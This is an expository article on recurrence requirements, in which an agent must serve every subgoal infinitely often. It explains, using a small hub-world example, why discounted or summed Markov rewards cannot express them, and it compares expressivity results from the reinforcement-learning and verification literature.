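# Requirements that every subgoal be served infinitely often, and why discounted reward sums cannot express them

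## What it means for every subgoal to recur

Some tasks have no last step. A patrol robot has to keep returning to every room of a building, and an operating system's scheduler has to keep giving every waiting program a turn. An agent fails at such a task if it abandons one part, however well it does the others. Under a *recurrence requirement*, the agent must serve each of k subgoals infinitely often over a run that never ends. A subgoal that the agent serves only finitely many times, or never, is a *neglected subgoal*.

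Two fields deal with tasks of this kind, in different languages. In formal verification, engineers prove that a program or controller behaves as intended, usually using temporal logic, which has operators for time. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) calls the systems in question "reactive" because their main job is to keep up an interaction with their surroundings rather than to deliver a result and stop. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, and researchers usually state its task as a sum of those rewards in which later ones count for less. A world with three states is enough to introduce nearly all the terms needed to ask precisely whether such a sum can express a recurrence requirement.

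### The hub world

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state; a finite set of actions; and, for each state and action, a probability for each possible next state. This definition and the definitions of runs, policies and labels below follow *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021).

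The *hub world* is about the smallest MDP in which an agent can neglect a subgoal. The agent starts at a hub H. From H it can go to room A or room B, and from either room the only action leads back to H. Every move takes one step and succeeds with probability 1. The task is to visit each room infinitely often.

A *run* is one infinite sequence of states and actions. In the hub world the actions can be inferred from the states, so H A H B H A H B … fully describes a run. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. The most general kind uses the whole history so far to assign a probability to each action. A policy is *positional* if it looks only at the current state, *finite-memory* if it also keeps a bounded record of the past, and *deterministic* if it always gives one action probability 1.

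An MDP and a policy determine the probability of every finite beginning of a run. At each step, we multiply the probability that the policy picks the action by the probability that the world then moves to the next state, and the product over all steps is the probability of the beginning. If the agent flips a fair coin at H, the beginning H A H A has probability ½ × 1 × ½ = ¼. These probabilities extend in exactly one way to sets of infinite runs, by a standard theorem of measure theory. The extension assigns probabilities to events that no finite beginning decides, such as the agent visiting B infinitely often.

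Requirements are easier to reuse if they are stated in terms of subgoals rather than particular states. A *labelling* makes this possible by assigning to each state the set of basic statements that are true there. In the hub world, *a* is true only in room A, *b* is true only in room B, and neither is true at H. Labels can also be attached to transitions, as in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024). A requirement can then involve actions too, such as reaching a state without ever taking a certain action. The *satisfaction probability* of a policy is the probability that it produces a run whose sequence of labels meets the requirement.

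Even an optimal policy may satisfy the requirement with probability less than 1. Suppose the agent had to pass through an entrance before reaching H, and with probability 0.1 it fell from there into a cellar with no exit. Then no policy could satisfy the requirement with probability above 0.9, and a policy that reached 0.9 would be optimal.

### From "always" and "eventually" to "infinitely often"

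In linear temporal logic (LTL), the formula □φ, "always φ", holds at a moment of a run if φ holds at that moment and every later one. The formula ◇φ, "eventually φ", holds if φ holds at that moment or some later one. Both are abbreviations built from the basic operator "until". The formula ◇φ is short for "true until φ", and □φ is short for "not eventually not φ". Some papers write G and F for □ and ◇, including *Translating Omega-Regular Specifications to Average Objectives for Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2022).

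Nesting the two gives □◇*a*, which means that at every moment of the run, a visit to A is either happening or still to come. This is the same as visiting A infinitely often. If there were only finitely many visits, ◇*a* would be false one step after the last, so □◇*a* would be false too. If there are infinitely many, another visit always lies ahead, so ◇*a* is true at every moment.

The order of the operators matters. Unlike □◇*a*, ◇□*a* means that from some moment on *a* always holds. The negation of □◇*a* is ◇□¬*a*, which means that from some moment on *a* never holds. A run therefore neglects room A exactly when ◇□¬*a* holds on it.

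The recurrence requirement for k subgoals is the conjunction □◇*g*₁ ∧ □◇*g*₂ ∧ … ∧ □◇*g*ₖ. In terms of states, it is a *generalized Büchi condition*, which a run meets if it visits each of k given sets of states F₁, …, Fₖ infinitely often. For the hub world, the sets are {A} and {B}, and the formula is □◇*a* ∧ □◇*b*.

With k = 1, this is a plain Büchi condition, the acceptance rule of Büchi automata, which are finite machines that read infinite sequences. Kazemi and colleagues use a version based on transitions instead of states, in which the automaton accepts if at least one transition from a list of accepting transitions occurs infinitely often in its run. The generalized rule has k such lists and requires at least one transition from each list to occur infinitely often.

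The condition puts no limit on waiting times. An agent that goes to B on trips 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and to A on all the others, meets it just as well as an agent that alternates.

### Four conditions that are easy to confuse with it

In ordinary speech, "visit both rooms, and keep doing it" can also be understood as several other conditions. The table lists the requirement and four similar conditions, and shows whether each of three runs of the hub world satisfies them. In the second run, the agent visits B once and then goes only to A. In the third, it never visits B.

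| Condition | Formula | H A H B H A H B … | H B H A H A H A … | H A H A H A … |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rooms infinitely often (the requirement) | □◇*a* ∧ □◇*b* | yes | no | no |
| Each room at least once | ◇*a* ∧ ◇*b* | yes | yes | no |
| Both at the same moment, infinitely often | □◇(*a* ∧ *b*) | no | no | no |
| At least one room infinitely often | □◇(*a* ∨ *b*) | yes | yes | yes |
| Each from some point on, without a break | ◇□*a* ∧ ◇□*b* | no | no | no |

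Any two rows differ in some column, except "both at the same moment" and "each from some point on". These both fail on every run of the hub world, because the agent is never in two rooms at once. We can separate them if we add a gallery C, one step from H and one step back, with a view into both rooms, so that *a* and *b* are both true there. On the run H C H C …, *a* and *b* are true together infinitely often, but neither stays true from some point on, because both become false at every return to H.

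The five conditions are ordered by strength. If *a* holds from step m on and *b* from step n on, then both hold together at every step from the later of the two, so "each from some point on" implies "both at the same moment". That implies the requirement, which implies both "each at least once" and "at least one infinitely often". The risk for a designer is substituting one of the weaker conditions for the requirement. For example, "at least one room infinitely often" places no constraint on the agent in the hub world, because every trip from H ends in some room whatever the agent does.

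Manna and Pnueli sort properties by whether a good thing has to happen at every moment, at least once, infinitely often, or permanently after some initial stretch. Their algebra also explains where two of the look-alikes come from. They mark certain finite beginnings of a run as good, and a recurrence property is then the set of runs with infinitely many good beginnings. Let the good beginnings for A be those that end in A, and likewise for B. Pooling the two sets gives "A infinitely often *or* B infinitely often", the fourth row of the table. Keeping only the beginnings that are good for both gives the third row, which is much too strong for "and" because each such beginning has to end in a state where *a* and *b* are true together.

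A slightly less direct construction works for "and". A beginning counts as good if it ends in the first visit to B since some visit to A. If both rooms recur, infinitely many beginnings are good. Conversely, if infinitely many are good, then B recurs, and so does A, because the agent must visit A between one such visit to B and the next. This turns two recurring subgoals into a single recurring event, but recognising that event takes memory, because whether a visit to B counts depends on whether the agent has been to A since its last visit to B.

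### What a finite observation can settle

Verification has an older and coarser division of requirements into safety ("some bad thing never happens") and liveness ("some good thing eventually happens"). *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives a formal definition of liveness alongside one of safety. It treats a property P as any set of infinite sequences of states.

P is a *safety* property if every sequence outside P has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to a sequence in P. This means that every violation happens at an identifiable step and cannot be undone. For example, "Never enter the same room on two trips in a row" is a safety property of the hub world, and any sequence that begins H A H A violates it, whatever follows.

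P is a *liveness* property if every finite beginning α has some infinite continuation β such that α followed by β is in P, so no finite beginning rules P out. One of Alpern and Schneider's examples is starvation freedom, a recurrence requirement with one subgoal, which requires that a process make progress infinitely often.

The conjunction of two liveness properties need not be a liveness property, so showing that □◇*a* and □◇*b* are each liveness properties does not show that their conjunction is one. For example, "from some trip on, the agent goes only to A" and "from some trip on, the agent goes only to B" are both liveness properties, since after any beginning the agent can still settle on either room. But no run satisfies both, so their conjunction is not a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider use such a pair to show that, given at least two states, every property is the intersection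 of two liveness properties.

The joint requirement therefore needs its own argument. Any finite beginning of a run in the hub world can be extended to a run that meets the requirement. If the agent is in a room, it returns to H, and from then on it alternates between the rooms, so the whole run visits each room infinitely often. With k subgoals, the agent serves them in rotation.

The argument proves more than liveness, because the same continuation works after any beginning. Alpern and Schneider called a property P *absolute liveness* if P is not empty and adding any finite beginning to any sequence in P gives another sequence in P. The recurrence requirement meets this stricter definition, since a sequence that visits every subgoal infinitely often still does so after a finite beginning is added. They rejected absolute liveness as a general definition of liveness because it excludes properties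 that clearly belong, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". A sequence with no requests and no answers satisfies that property, but adding a single request at the front violates it. Kazemi and colleagues restrict their learning method to absolute liveness properties, partly because no finite stretch of behaviour can make such a property impossible to satisfy.

Liveness means that no finite record of a run can refute the requirement. Some liveness properties can still be confirmed by a finite record. For example, two trips can be enough to confirm "each room at least once". No finite record can confirm the recurrence requirement, because after any beginning the agent may go to A on every remaining trip. A log of a million perfect alternations is consistent both with a run that goes on alternating and with one that never enters B again. The negation of the requirement is therefore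 also a liveness property.

Alpern and Schneider quantify over all sequences of states, whether or not a given world can produce them. However, an observer with both the log and a map of the world can sometimes tell that the requirement can no longer be met, as when the log shows that the agent fell into the cellar and the map shows that the cellar has no exit.

A specification still needs its liveness part. Manna and Pnueli recall a classic mistake in specifying mutual exclusion, the rule that two processes must not execute a critical section of code at the same time. If the specifier writes down that rule but forgets to add that each process trying to enter must eventually get in, then a program that lets no process in is a correct implementation. Similarly, if the agent in a hub world could wait at H, it could satisfy the rule against entering the same room on two trips in a row by never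 leaving H.

### Which policies meet the requirement

A deterministic positional policy makes the same choice every time it is in the same state. The hub world offers a choice only at H, so there are two such policies. One produces H A H A … and never visits B, and the other produces H B H B … and never visits A, so both have satisfaction probability 0.

One bit of memory fixes this by recording which room comes next. At H the agent reads the bit and goes to that room, and on entering the room it flips the bit. This policy always produces the run H A H B H A H B …, so its satisfaction probability is 1. Kazemi and colleagues describe a finite-memory policy in general as a finite set of memory states with a starting one, a rule for updating the memory, and a rule that picks the next action from the current state and memory. The policy here has two memory states, one for each value of the bit.

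An agent without memory can also meet the requirement by choosing at random. Suppose it flips a fair coin at H on every trip to decide between A and B. After any given trip, the probability that the next n trips all lead to A is (½)ⁿ, which approaches 0 as n grows, so the probability that the agent never enters B again is 0. A run neglects B only if there is some trip after which the agent never enters B. There are only countably many trips, and a countable union of events of probability 0 has probability 0, so the probability that a run neglects B is 0. The same argument applies to A, so the satisfaction probability is 1. Even a policy that chooses B with probability 0.01 meets the requirement with probability 1, although it visits B on average only once in a hundred trips.

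Alternation is slightly better than the coin flip because it makes a neglectful run impossible. Under the coin flip, the run H A H A H A …, which never visits B, is possible but has probability 0. Visits to B are always four steps apart under alternation, while with the fair coin they average four steps apart and a single wait can be arbitrarily long.

A memoryless random policy is enough here, which is an instance of a general result. Chatterjee, De Alfaro and Henzinger (2004), in *Trading memory for randomness*, report that MDPs have randomized memoryless optimal policies for all Müller objectives. A Müller objective is any requirement that depends only on which states a run visits infinitely often, so the generalized Büchi condition is one. Definitions of "positional" vary. Under the definition of Alur and colleagues, the coin flip is positional because it depends only on the current state,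 whereas Kazemi and colleagues also require a positional policy to be deterministic. This report uses the broader sense, so it needs the adjective "deterministic" to describe the two failing policies.

### Two ways of adding up rewards

Reinforcement learning assigns each run a number instead of a yes-or-no verdict. In the simplest case, the designer attaches a *Markov reward* to each transition, a number that does not depend on what happened earlier. A run produces a sequence of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, …, and there are two standard ways to combine them into one value.

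The *discounted return* uses a discount factor γ strictly between 0 and 1:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The value of a policy is the expected discounted return of the run it produces. Discounting keeps the return finite. If no reward exceeds 1, the return cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for γ = 0.9.

The *limit-average reward* is the average reward per step in the long run. For a policy, Alur and colleagues define it as

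lim inf, as t → ∞, of E[(r₀ + r₁ + … + rₜ₋₁) / t]

where E stands for the expected value. The lower limit is there because the averages need not settle down. If the reward is 1 for one step, 0 for two, 1 for four, 0 for eight and so on, the average keeps swinging between about one third and two thirds. Kazemi and colleagues take the upper limit instead. Under a finite-memory policy in a finite MDP the expected averages do converge, and the two definitions agree.

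As an example, let the reward be 1 for each step into room B and 0 for every other step. The alternating run H A H B H A H B … then earns 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, and so on. With γ = 0.9 its discounted return is

0.9² + 0.9⁶ + 0.9¹⁰ + … = 0.81 / (1 − 0.6561) ≈ 2.36

and its limit-average reward is ¼. Now let the agent make a hundred trips to A first and only then begin to alternate. Those trips take 200 steps, so every later reward shrinks by the factor 0.9²⁰⁰, and the discounted return falls to less than two billionths. The limit-average reward is still ¼.

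Both runs meet the recurrence requirement. A finite stretch at the start of a run affects neither whether the run meets the requirement nor its limit average, and Kazemi and colleagues give this similarity as a reason for pairing the two. But an agent that enters B only on trips 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on meets the requirement and has a limit-average reward of 0. The choice of reward matters as much as how it is added up. If the agent earned 1 for entering either room, every run of the hub world would have the same discounted return and the same limit average, including the runs that neglect a room.

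## What it means for a reward to express a requirement

A reward of 1 for entering either room fails in the hub world, because every run then earns the same. This does not show that every reward fails. Researchers have proved both that rewards can express recurrence requirements and that they cannot, and the theorems are compatible because "express" has a different meaning in each.

### Four senses of "express"

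Whether a reward expresses a requirement depends on how the rewards along a run are combined into a *return*, which here means either their discounted sum or their limit average.

1. *Threshold sense.* There is a number c such that a run meets the requirement exactly when its return is at least c.
2. *Known-world sense.* In one particular MDP, with known transition probabilities, every policy with the highest expected return also has the highest satisfaction probability.
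3. *All-worlds sense.* A single recipe produces the reward without knowing the transition probabilities, and whatever those probabilities turn out to be, every policy with the highest expected return has the highest satisfaction probability.
4. *Ranking sense.* In one particular MDP, one policy has a higher expected return than another exactly when it has a higher satisfaction probability.

The all-worlds sense comes from Alur and colleagues, who call such a recipe an *optimality-preserving specification translation*. It is a computable function that takes the states, actions, starting state, labelling and requirement, and returns a reward, together with a discount factor if there is one. The designer must choose the reward before knowing the transition probabilities, and whatever they are, every reward-optimal policy must also maximise the probability of satisfying the requirement.

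A reward can express a requirement without making every policy that meets it optimal. In the hub world, the reward may rank alternation above the coin flip, although both meet the requirement with probability 1, as long as it never makes a policy that neglects a subgoal optimal.

### How the senses are related

The ranking sense implies the known-world sense, because identical rankings have the same top policies. The all-worlds sense also implies the known-world sense, whatever the probabilities are. None of the other implications holds in general, and a single reward in the hub world shows much of this.

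Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it enters a different room from the one it entered last, and 0 otherwise. This *switch reward* needs one bit of memory to record the last room entered. Let the record start at B, so that the first entry into A earns a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, four policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Expected discounted return | Satisfaction probability |
|---|---|---|
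| Alternate, starting with A | 5.26 | 1 |
| Alternate for ten trips, then go only to B | 4.62 | 0 |
| Flip a fair coin on every trip | 2.63 | 1 |
| Go to A for a hundred trips, then alternate | 1.00 | 1 |

The switch reward expresses the requirement in the known-world sense. Alternation earns the maximum on every trip, and any policy that sometimes repeats a room earns strictly less, so every optimal policy alternates with probability 1. But the reward ranks some suboptimal policies incorrectly, since the policy that eventually abandons A earns more than the coin flip. No threshold on the return separates runs that meet the requirement from runs that don't, because the second and fourth policies each produce a single run, and the run that neglects A has the higher return.

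When outcomes are random, a policy that maximizes expected return may not maximize the probability of meeting a requirement, even if a return threshold separates the runs that meet it from those that don't. Suppose a run meets the requirement exactly when its return is at least 1. One action gives a return of 1 for certain, and another gives 10 or 0 with equal probability. The second action has the higher expected return, 5 rather than 1, but it meets the requirement only half the time, while the first always does. This problem does not arise in a deterministic environment, because an optimal policy there produces only runs with the maximum return, which reach the threshold if any run does.

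All four senses can hold at once. For the requirement "reach a state where *b* is true", Alur and colleagues use a limit-average reward that is 0 at each step until *b* has been true and 1 at each step from then on. A run's limit average is 1 if it reaches such a state and 0 otherwise, so in every world, each policy's value equals its probability of satisfying the requirement.

The all-worlds sense usually matters most to someone training an agent. People use reinforcement learning largely because they do not know the transition probabilities, so they cannot rely on a reward that is right only for certain probabilities. Someone who does know them can settle for the known-world sense. The ranking sense matters when training stops short of an optimal policy, as it often does. With the switch reward, a learner whose return has risen from 2.63 to 4.62 may have gone from satisfying the requirement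 to violating it. The threshold sense matters to someone who wants to judge individual runs by their returns.

Alur and colleagues prove that discounted rewards fail in the all-worlds sense even for "reach *b* at least once", and even if the reward may depend on the whole history. According to *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, limit-average rewards with memory succeed in the all-worlds sense, but without memory they cannot in general preserve optimality, even when the probabilities are known.

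### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked the known-world question about a much wider class of tasks. They start from the behaviour that a designer wants and ask whether any Markov reward would make a reward-maximising agent produce it. Naming one optimal policy is too crude a description of a task for them. In a grid with a goal and a fire, it does not say whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still. They therefore define a task in three ways:

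- A *set of acceptable policies* is any non-empty set of deterministic positional policies. A reward realises it if all the acceptable policies are optimal and every other policy has a strictly lower expected return from the starting state.
- A *policy ordering* is a partial ranking of the deterministic positional policies, which the expected returns must reproduce.
- A *trajectory ordering* is a partial ranking of finite sequences of some fixed length N, which their discounted returns over N steps must reproduce. It can express preferences such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal within twenty.

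The main negative theorem in "On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" is that for each kind of task the paper considers, there is some world and some task of that kind in it that no Markov reward realises. One example is a grid in which the agent should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Another resembles "exclusive or". The agent can take action x or y in each of two states, and it should take x in exactly one of them.

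Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, adapt this second example to a world where both actions lead from each state to the other, which makes the reason easy to see. The action has no effect on where the agent goes, so the expected return is a sum of two terms, one for the choice made on the left and one for the choice made on the right. Write V(xy) for the return of using x on the left and y on the right. Then

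V(xy) + V(yx) = V(xx) + V(yy)

because each side contains the same four terms. If the two acceptable policies xy and yx both have the optimal value, then xx and yy must have it too, since neither can exceed it and their sum is the same. A Markov reward cannot make the value of a choice on the left depend on the choice on the right.

Some tasks can be expressed only under a looser criterion, which Abel and colleagues also consider. It requires every acceptable policy to beat every unacceptable one, but the acceptable policies need not be equally good. The set {xx, xy, yx} is then realisable, by giving y a lower reward than x in both states. It is not realisable under the strict criterion, because the equation makes yy optimal as well.

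In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) informally restate the negative theorem as holding for any finite world. This version is stronger than the original theorem, and it is false. In a world with a single state, a designer can realise any set of acceptable policies by giving a reward of 1 for the acceptable actions and 0 for the rest.

### Building a reward when one exists

Abel and colleagues also give a procedure that finds a suitable reward in polynomial time, or reports that there is none. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

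1. List the *fringe*, which consists of the policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one action.
2. For each acceptable policy and each fringe policy, compute how often it is expected to visit each state, with later visits discounted. The expected return is then a weighted sum of the unknown rewards.
3. Require the acceptable policies to have equal returns, and each fringe policy to fall short of them by at least a margin ε.
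4. Choose the rewards that make ε as large as possible, which is a linear program. If the largest ε is positive, output the rewards. Otherwise, report that no Markov reward realises the task.

The fringe keeps the problem small, since the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. The procedure must be able to use any real number as a reward. If the designer restricts rewards to a finite list of values, the problem becomes NP-hard, so a fast general algorithm is unlikely.

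Inexpressible tasks also occur among randomly generated ones. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, in worlds with typically four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no reward that expressed them. The share of sets that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They caution that such trends may depend on their choice of worlds.

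The negative theorem does not by itself show that rewards cannot express the recurrence requirement. The definition covers only deterministic positional policies, and the hub world has two, both of which fail the requirement. The set of acceptable policies would therefore be empty, which the definition does not allow. Trajectory orderings do not help, because a sequence of fixed length cannot determine whether a room is visited infinitely often.

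If we include the last room in the state, the task fits. The MDP then has four deterministic positional policies: always A, always B, always repeat the last room, and alternate. Only alternation is acceptable. Its fringe consists of always A and always B. Under the switch reward with γ = 0.9, these earn 1 and 0, while alternation earns 5.26, so the linear program has a solution with a margin of at least 4.26. Adding the last room to the state changes the MDP, and Alur and colleagues point out that such changes fall outside the scope of Abel and colleagues' analysis.

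Abel and colleagues extend their procedure to finite collections of worlds with the same states and actions, and it finds a reward that works in all of them if there is one. They also prove that there may be no such reward even when the task is realisable in each world separately. This is the difference between the known-world sense and the all-worlds sense. They conclude that a designer has to know precisely which world the agent will inhabit.

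### Ranking the policies of the hub world

In the hub world, no discounted reward can express the requirement in the ranking sense, however much memory it uses. A positional policy chooses A with a fixed probability q on every trip. It satisfies the requirement with probability 1 if q is strictly between 0 and 1, and with probability 0 if q is 0 or 1. A return that ranks these policies correctly must therefore be the same for all q strictly between 0 and 1, and lower at both ends.

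Start with a Markov reward. Let a be the discounted reward of one trip to A, counted from the moment the agent leaves H, and let b be the same for B. Each trip takes two steps, so the expected return is

J(q) = (q·a + (1 − q)·b) / (1 − γ²)

which is a straight line in q. If J is constant between the ends, the line is flat, and the neglectful policies at the ends earn just as much as the others.

If the reward can depend on the whole history so far but stays within fixed bounds, J need not be a straight line, but it is still continuous. The expected reward from the first n trips is a polynomial in q, because each sequence of n choices has a probability of the form qⁱ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ. The contribution of later trips shrinks to 0 uniformly in q as n grows. J is therefore a uniform limit of polynomials, so it is continuous. If J is constant between the ends, it must have that same value at the ends.

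Suppose γ = 0.9 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that returns lie between 0 and 10. A policy with q = 0.999 chooses A on all of the first fifty trips with probability 0.951, and rewards after those trips account for less than 0.01% of the maximum return. Its expected return therefore differs by less than 0.5 from that of the policy that never visits B. This difference approaches 0 as q approaches 1, even though the first policy satisfies the requirement with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.

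The argument does not rule out expressing the requirement in the known-world sense. It applies to the switch reward as it does to any other reward, yet all of the switch reward's optimal policies alternate.

### Seventeen formalisms compared

Subramani and colleagues use the same continuity argument in a comparison of 17 formalisms for specifying objectives. By their definition, one formalism expresses another if, in every finite world, it can induce every ranking of positional policies, including randomized ones, that the other can. They determined whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs. They compared rankings rather than optimal policies partly because finding an optimal policy is sometimes infeasible, and in those cases a correct ranking is more likely to give an effective training signal.

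The four formalisms that matter most here are discounted Markov rewards, limit-average rewards without memory, LTL formulas with policies ranked by their probability of satisfying the formula, and discounted *reward machines*. A reward machine is a finite automaton that reads the run and outputs rewards that depend on both its own state and the current transition. The switch reward is an example with two automaton states.

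The table combines four of their example rankings with the hub-world requirement.

| Ranking to express | Discounted Markov reward | Discounted reward machine | Limit-average reward | LTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never leaving a state beats leaving it with any positive probability per step, and all policies that may leave tie | no | no | yes | yes |
| Three deterministic policies, each repeating its own action forever, in strict order | yes | yes | yes | no |
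| One of two routes into the same final loop is better | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Using x in exactly one of two states is better | no | yes | no | yes |
| Both rooms of the hub world infinitely often | no | no | no | yes |

The "never leaving" ranking has a jump like the one in the hub world. An agent that leaves with probability 0.001 per step is certain to leave eventually, and in that example it can never return. In a deterministic world, an LTL formula cannot rank three policies in strict order, because each policy produces one run and the formula is either true or false of that run. A limit average does not depend on the route the agent took into the final loop.

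With limit-average rewards, the average can jump in some environments, but in the hub world it is again a straight line in q, because the agent always returns to H and no choice has permanent consequences. Like discounted Markov rewards, limit-average rewards cannot express the "exactly one" ranking, because the long-run average is also a sum of one term for each state.

Subramani and colleagues conclude that reward machines, LTL and limit-average rewards can each express a task that the other two cannot. Among the four formalisms in the table, only reward machines fully contain one of the others, since a machine with one state is a Markov reward. In the ranking sense, average reward and temporal logic can each express some things that Markov reward cannot, but each also fails to express some things that Markov reward can. This qualifies a more recent overview by Abel and Ho, which lists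 both as more expressive than Markov reward.

Abel and Ho also report a 2023 theorem by Bowling and colleagues that a Markov reward, with a discount that may vary from one experience to the next, can represent exactly those preferences over policies that satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and a further axiom about time. The four axioms are the classical conditions for maximising an expected utility. They do not rule out the recurrence requirement, because satisfaction probability is itself an expected utility, with utility 1 for a run that meets the requirement and 0 for any other. But the theorem relates preferences between policies to preferences between finite outcomes, so it is poorly suited to a requirement that no finite record can show to be met or violated.

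*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) gives reward machines more memory, which extends them to tasks that finite automata cannot recognise, such as those that involve counting. Discounted rewards would still fail to express the requirement in the ranking sense, because the continuity argument applies however much memory they have.

### What the restriction to positional policies hides

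A reward can rank every positional policy correctly and still encode the wrong requirement. Consider a limit-average reward machine for the hub world that gives a reward of 0 until the agent has visited both rooms and 1 per step from then on. If q is strictly between 0 and 1, the agent eventually visits both rooms with probability 1, so the value is 1. If q is 0 or 1, the value is 0. The machine therefore ranks every positional policy of the hub world exactly as the recurrence requirement does. But it encodes the weaker condition "each room at least once", so it also assigns value 1 to a policy that visits B once and then goes only to A.

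Subramani and colleagues acknowledge that they restrict their analysis to positional policies, which they chose because common algorithms such as Q-learning produce only these. Their negative results also hold for policies with memory, though some of their positive results do not. The negative results extend because a ranking of all policies includes a ranking of the positional ones. They do not determine how hard each formalism is to optimise, but they suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable in general.

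The comparison matters for *reward learning*, in which a system infers the reward from human judgements because no one can easily write it down. Subramani and colleagues cite a 2017 experiment in which Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model that led a simulated agent to do backflips. Many such models assign a number to each transition, which assumes that a Markov reward can express the task. If it cannot, more human feedback will not help, because the model cannot represent the right objective. Subramani and colleagues call for reward learning in other formalisms and cite early attempts with reward machines, LTL and limit-average rewards.

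## Why adding up a reward for each subgoal can neglect one of them

A designer might try to get an agent to serve two subgoals by rewarding it for each. In the hub world, the agent would receive a reward r_A for every step into room A and r_B for every step into room B, and would maximise the total. Designers often combine aims like this. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), the reward for AI agents that search for information is the score of the final answer plus 0.25 times the agent's progress in retrieving evidence. Both measures lie between 0 and 1, so a perfect answer always receives a higher reward than a worthless one, however the retrieval went. The designers wanted a trade-off between the two aims, and the weight determines how much retrieval progress counts against answer quality. A recurrence requirement allows no trade-off, because no number of visits to A makes up for abandoning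 B.

### Every Markov reward fails in the hub world

As in the argument about rankings, let x and y be the discounted values of one trip to A and one trip to B. If the designer rewards only entering rooms, then x = r_A and y = r_B, but a Markov reward function may also reward moves on the way back.

That argument covered only positional policies. Now take any policy, even one that remembers the whole past. Number the trips 0, 1, 2, … and let pₙ be the probability that trip n goes to A. Trip n begins at step 2n, so the expected return is the sum over all n of

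γ²ⁿ · (pₙ·x + (1 − pₙ)·y)

which equals

(w·x + (1 − w)·y) / (1 − γ²), with w = (1 − γ²)(p₀ + γ²p₁ + γ⁴p₂ + …)

w lies between 0 and 1. The policy "always A" has w = 1 and "always B" has w = 0, so every other policy's return is a weighted mix of the returns of these two. A weighted mix of two numbers cannot exceed the larger, so one of these two policies that serve only one subgoal is always optimal.

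If x is larger than y, only w = 1 reaches the maximum. This requires every pₙ to be 1, so an optimal agent never enters B. If y is larger, it never enters A. If x and y are equal, all policies tie. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for each room, they all earn 5.26. If the designer raises the reward for A to 1.01, "always A" earns 5.32 and alternation earns 5.29. Tuning the weights does not help, because no weights require an optimal agent to visit both rooms. A learner that estimates x and y from experience will seldom get exactly equal estimates, so it may settle on one room by accident even when the rewards are equal.

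Limit averages give almost the same result. Let X and Y be the undiscounted rewards of a trip to A and a trip to B. The average reward over the first n trips is again a mix of two values, X/2 and Y/2, so no policy does better than always making the trip with the larger reward. Unlike discounting, averaging does not penalise rare visits to the other place. Suppose X is larger than Y. An agent that goes to B only on trips 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on then has the same limit average as one that never goes there. Both agents are optimal, but only the first meets the requirement.

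Even with γ closer to 1 or no discounting, the agent would therefore still have an optimal policy that neglects a room. The switch reward succeeds even at γ = 0.9, and it differs from the rewards in the proof only by one bit of memory.

### Why repeating one choice is always optimal

The hub world is a simple case of a general fact about Markov rewards. For any policy, let d(s, a) be the discounted share of time in which the agent is in state s and takes action a. This is (1 − γ) times the sum, over all steps t, of γᵗ times the probability that the agent does so at step t. The expected return is then

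the sum of d(s, a) · R(s, a) over all states and actions, divided by (1 − γ)

where R(s, a) is the expected reward for taking a in s. The return depends on the policy only through these shares, and it is linear in them.

The shares have to balance. The agent can be in a state only because it started there or because it arrived from somewhere, so every policy satisfies the equations

Σₐ d(s, a) = (1 − γ)·d₀(s) + γ · Σ P(s | s′, a′)·d(s′, a′)

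where d₀(s) is the probability of starting in s, and the last sum runs over all states s′ and actions a′. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) uses these equations, together with two standard facts. Every non-negative solution comes from some policy. And for any policy, however much memory it uses, there is a positional one with the same shares, which takes action a in state s with probability d(s, a)/Σ d(s, ·), the part of its time in s that the original policy spent on a.

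Alternation in the hub world has such a twin. With γ = 0.9 and A first, alternating gives the same shares as flipping a coin on every trip and going to A with probability 0.552. Flipping that coin only once, before the first trip, and then going to the chosen room forever also gives the same shares. The agent that flips once neglects a room in every run, so its satisfaction probability is 0, while the other two meet the requirement with probability 1. Yet all three earn the same expected return under every discounted Markov reward.

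The possible shares form a polytope, a region with flat sides and corners, and a linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner. If an agent uses two different actions in some state, its shares lie between those of two other policies, so they are not at a corner. Each corner therefore comes from a deterministic positional policy, and one of these policies is always optimal. In the hub world, the polytope is a line segment with "always A" at one end and "always B" at the other.

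The argument carries over to a weighted sum of any number of rewards, because such a sum is itself a Markov reward, as *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) points out. Long-run averages are also linear, in the long-run frequencies of states and actions. However, the argument requires the agent to see the whole state. *Geometry and Determinism of Optimal Stationary Control* (2015) studies agents that see only part of it. The set of frequencies they can achieve need not be convex, so the best policy may not be at a corner. For example, if an agent earns the switch reward but cannot see which room it entered last, it might go to A with probability q on every trip. It then switches rooms on a fraction 2q(1 − q) of its trips, which is largest when it uses a fair coin (q = 1/2).

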